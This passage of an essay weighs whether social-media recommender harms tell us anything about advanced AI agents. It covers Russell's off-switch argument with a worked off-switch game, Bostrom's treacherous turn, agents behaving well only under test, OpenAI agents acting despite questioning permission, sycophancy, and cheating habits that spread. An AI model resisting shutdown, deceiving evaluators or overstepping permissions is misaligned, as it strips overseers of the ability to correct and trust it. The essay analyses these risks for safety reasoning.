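Shah argues that people who mainly care about advanced AI should work on it directly. That argument has become stronger since general agents came into wide use, because researchers can now look for many of the same problems in the agents themselves. Recommenders still have one clear advantage in their years of records of what real people do.

### Shah's two objections

Shah also questions the evidence that recommenders do much harm. He went through the most widely read arguments and found them unconvincing, but his position was "who knows if there's a major problem with recommender systems or not".

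Shah noted that many of the alleged problems seem to be older than recommenders. He also discussed an interview in which the host pointed out that WhatsApp also had bad effects despite having no recommender or advertising, so perhaps neither was the cause. Critics sometimes cite companies' product changes as proof that they were right, but Shah replied that enough public pressure would produce changes whether or not the problem was serious. He was wary even of specialists who think there is a problem because, as far as he could tell, weak arguments had drawn them to the subject, which is another selection effect.

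Doubts of this kind have a surprisingly large effect on the Bayesian example. Feeds do no harm in 310 of the 1,000 imagined worlds, and optimizers tend to go wrong in only 30 of those, or about 10%. Someone who is 70% sure that feeds do harm should combine the two results:

0.7 × 39% + 0.3 × 10% ≈ 30%.

That is where this person started, because their numbers already implied a 69% chance of harm from feeds, and being 70% sure of it is almost the same. Someone who is 90% sure would move to 36%.

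Randomized experiments, such as the one on X, have since answered part of this objection. They support specific claims about anger and political opinions, but not the sweeping ones Shah criticized.

Shah's second objection would hold even if the harms were certain. He thinks the core problem with advanced AI is that it acts deliberately and plans in situations it hasn't met before, which recommenders don't do. In the discussion of Vendrov and Nixon's essay, a defender replied that a small but growing share of recommenders use reinforcement learning and can carry out complex new sequences of actions in a constantly changing world. Shah asked how anyone knew this. He thought most systems trained this way repeat what worked before, with possible exceptions among the largest, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero.

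Companies' publications since then mostly support Shah on recommenders. Kuaishou's program gains by turning viewers into followers, but nobody has shown that it invents new strategies for doing so. His objection is therefore a good reason to give feeds little weight as evidence about planning, but not a reason to feel safe, because today's agents already make plans and future agents will probably plan better.

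### Which way the differences cut

Planning makes deliberate strategies more dangerous and simple accidents less likely. A good planner might find profitable ways to change its users that a ranker would miss, or threats that keep prices high. It would also avoid pricing a textbook about flies at $23 million, because it could predict that nobody would buy it. But if its goal is wrong, better planning mostly makes the results worse.

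**Generality** lets a fault spread. A bad weight in Facebook's ranker affected Facebook's feed, but a general agent may carry a bad habit from one kind of work to another, as models did in Che and Wu's experiments with visible scores. Companies may also run one model for millions of customers, so a single fault would affect all of them at once. A single repair could reach all of them too, so the danger depends partly on how quickly people find the fault. Habits don't always spread, though. In Vaid's networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

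**Knowledge of its own situation** makes a bad agent more dangerous, because the agent may behave well only during tests. A well-behaved agent can use the same knowledge to notice that a task is impossible and report it.

The **ability to resist correction** is the difference with the highest stakes. Quanta Magazine reports Russell's view that robots with goals of their own will try to stop people from switching them off. They would do this even without a survival instinct, because a machine that is off can't achieve its goal. His standard example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

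His proposed solution is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Rohin Shah's newsletter summarizes a model of this called the off-switch game. In the game, an agent meant to serve one person can act at once, switch itself off, or wait while the person decides whether to allow the action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20.

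| Choice | Expected value to the person |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for the person, who always decides correctly | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

An agent that is unsure whether its action is good does best by waiting for the person to decide, so it leaves the off switch alone. But if it is *certain* that the action is worth 10, and the person wrongly stops good actions 10% of the time, then waiting is worth 9 and acting at once is worth 10, so the agent does better by ignoring the person. The newsletter also covers work by Ryan Carey, which found that an agent with mistaken beliefs about what people want may ignore the switch, and that is when people need it most. This difference points towards danger for an agent that is confident in its goal, and much less so for one that is suitably unsure. Which kind companies will build is an open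 question, and data on feeds can't settle it.

A wide **range of actions** makes every other fault more dangerous. AI and Faith quotes Russell's explanation that the standard model used to be safe enough because the machines were stupid and had few ways to act, so people had a good chance of switching them off and trying again. Unlike intelligence, an agent's range of actions can be restricted directly by limiting its permissions, although customers will pay for agents that can do more.

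**Reversibility** depends more on the task than on how capable the system is. Exchanges could cancel the worst trades of the 2010 flash crash, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, but nobody can make stolen information secret again. Agents will do both kinds of task, so some of their mistakes will be easier to undo than the harm from social media feeds, and others will be much harder.

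A better **grasp of what people mean** is the main difference in favor of safety. A ranker has to guess what people want from their clicks, while a language model can read a request and work out the unstated part, such as that someone who asks for a coffee doesn't want the agent to walk hundreds of miles to find one. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to improve this ability, and Shah writes that he would pay a lot for an assistant that learned his preferences about meeting times. But an agent that understands what people want may still not act on it. Two of OpenAI's agents questioned whether an action was allowed and then took it anyway, and an agent can also use a good understanding of people to flatter them.

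### When a good record misleads

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains how a record of fixes and improvements could mislead people into optimism. These systems have such a record. Regulators repaired the stock market, OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic model within days, and some newer models behave better in tests than older ones.

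Bostrom writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". He describes a future in which driverless trucks and military drones have occasional accidents, which become rarer as engineers make the systems smarter. The public learns from real data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a much more general system and test it in a closed environment, where its behavior improves as its intelligence grows. When they let it out, it turns against them.

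Nick Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for what happens when an AI that behaved well while it was weak becomes harmful once it is strong enough. In the most familiar version, the system cooperates while it is weak because it expects to gain more by waiting. But the turn doesn't require a long deception. Suppose an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it can do that only by being helpful, so every improvement in the AI pleases the sponsor more. Then it becomes capable enough to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain, which satisfies the goal better. The goal never changed, and the earlier good behavior was in a sense sincere, but it was a poor guide to what the system would do with more options.

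If an agent is waiting for a chance to misbehave, a good test result may be no evidence that it is trustworthy. Suppose people think there is a 30% chance that an agent is untrustworthy. If trustworthy and untrustworthy agents both pass a test 95% of the time, a pass leaves that estimate at 30%. If untrustworthy agents make mistakes and pass only 65% of the time, a pass lowers it to about 23%.

This suggests, in reply to Bostrom, that systems should become good at deception gradually, and that their early attempts should be clumsy enough for people to catch some of them. The false reports that OpenAI disclosed might be examples. But this reply works only for deception, so it doesn't address the example of the sponsor and the electrodes, where there is no dishonesty to catch until the AI has the new idea.

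Bostrom's story is also hard to test, because a safe AI and one that is biding its time could produce the same record for years. If people treated every good result as a possible trick, no evidence could reassure them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that the gaps in current testing are a reason to test more but don't show that a hidden capability exists. It also distinguishes having a dangerous capability from being inclined to use it, and tests for one can miss the other.

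The useful test of the sponsor's AI would be to offer it new options in a setting where it could do no harm and see whether it still helped as it had before. Researchers can only test options they have thought of, though, and a far more capable system might think of others.
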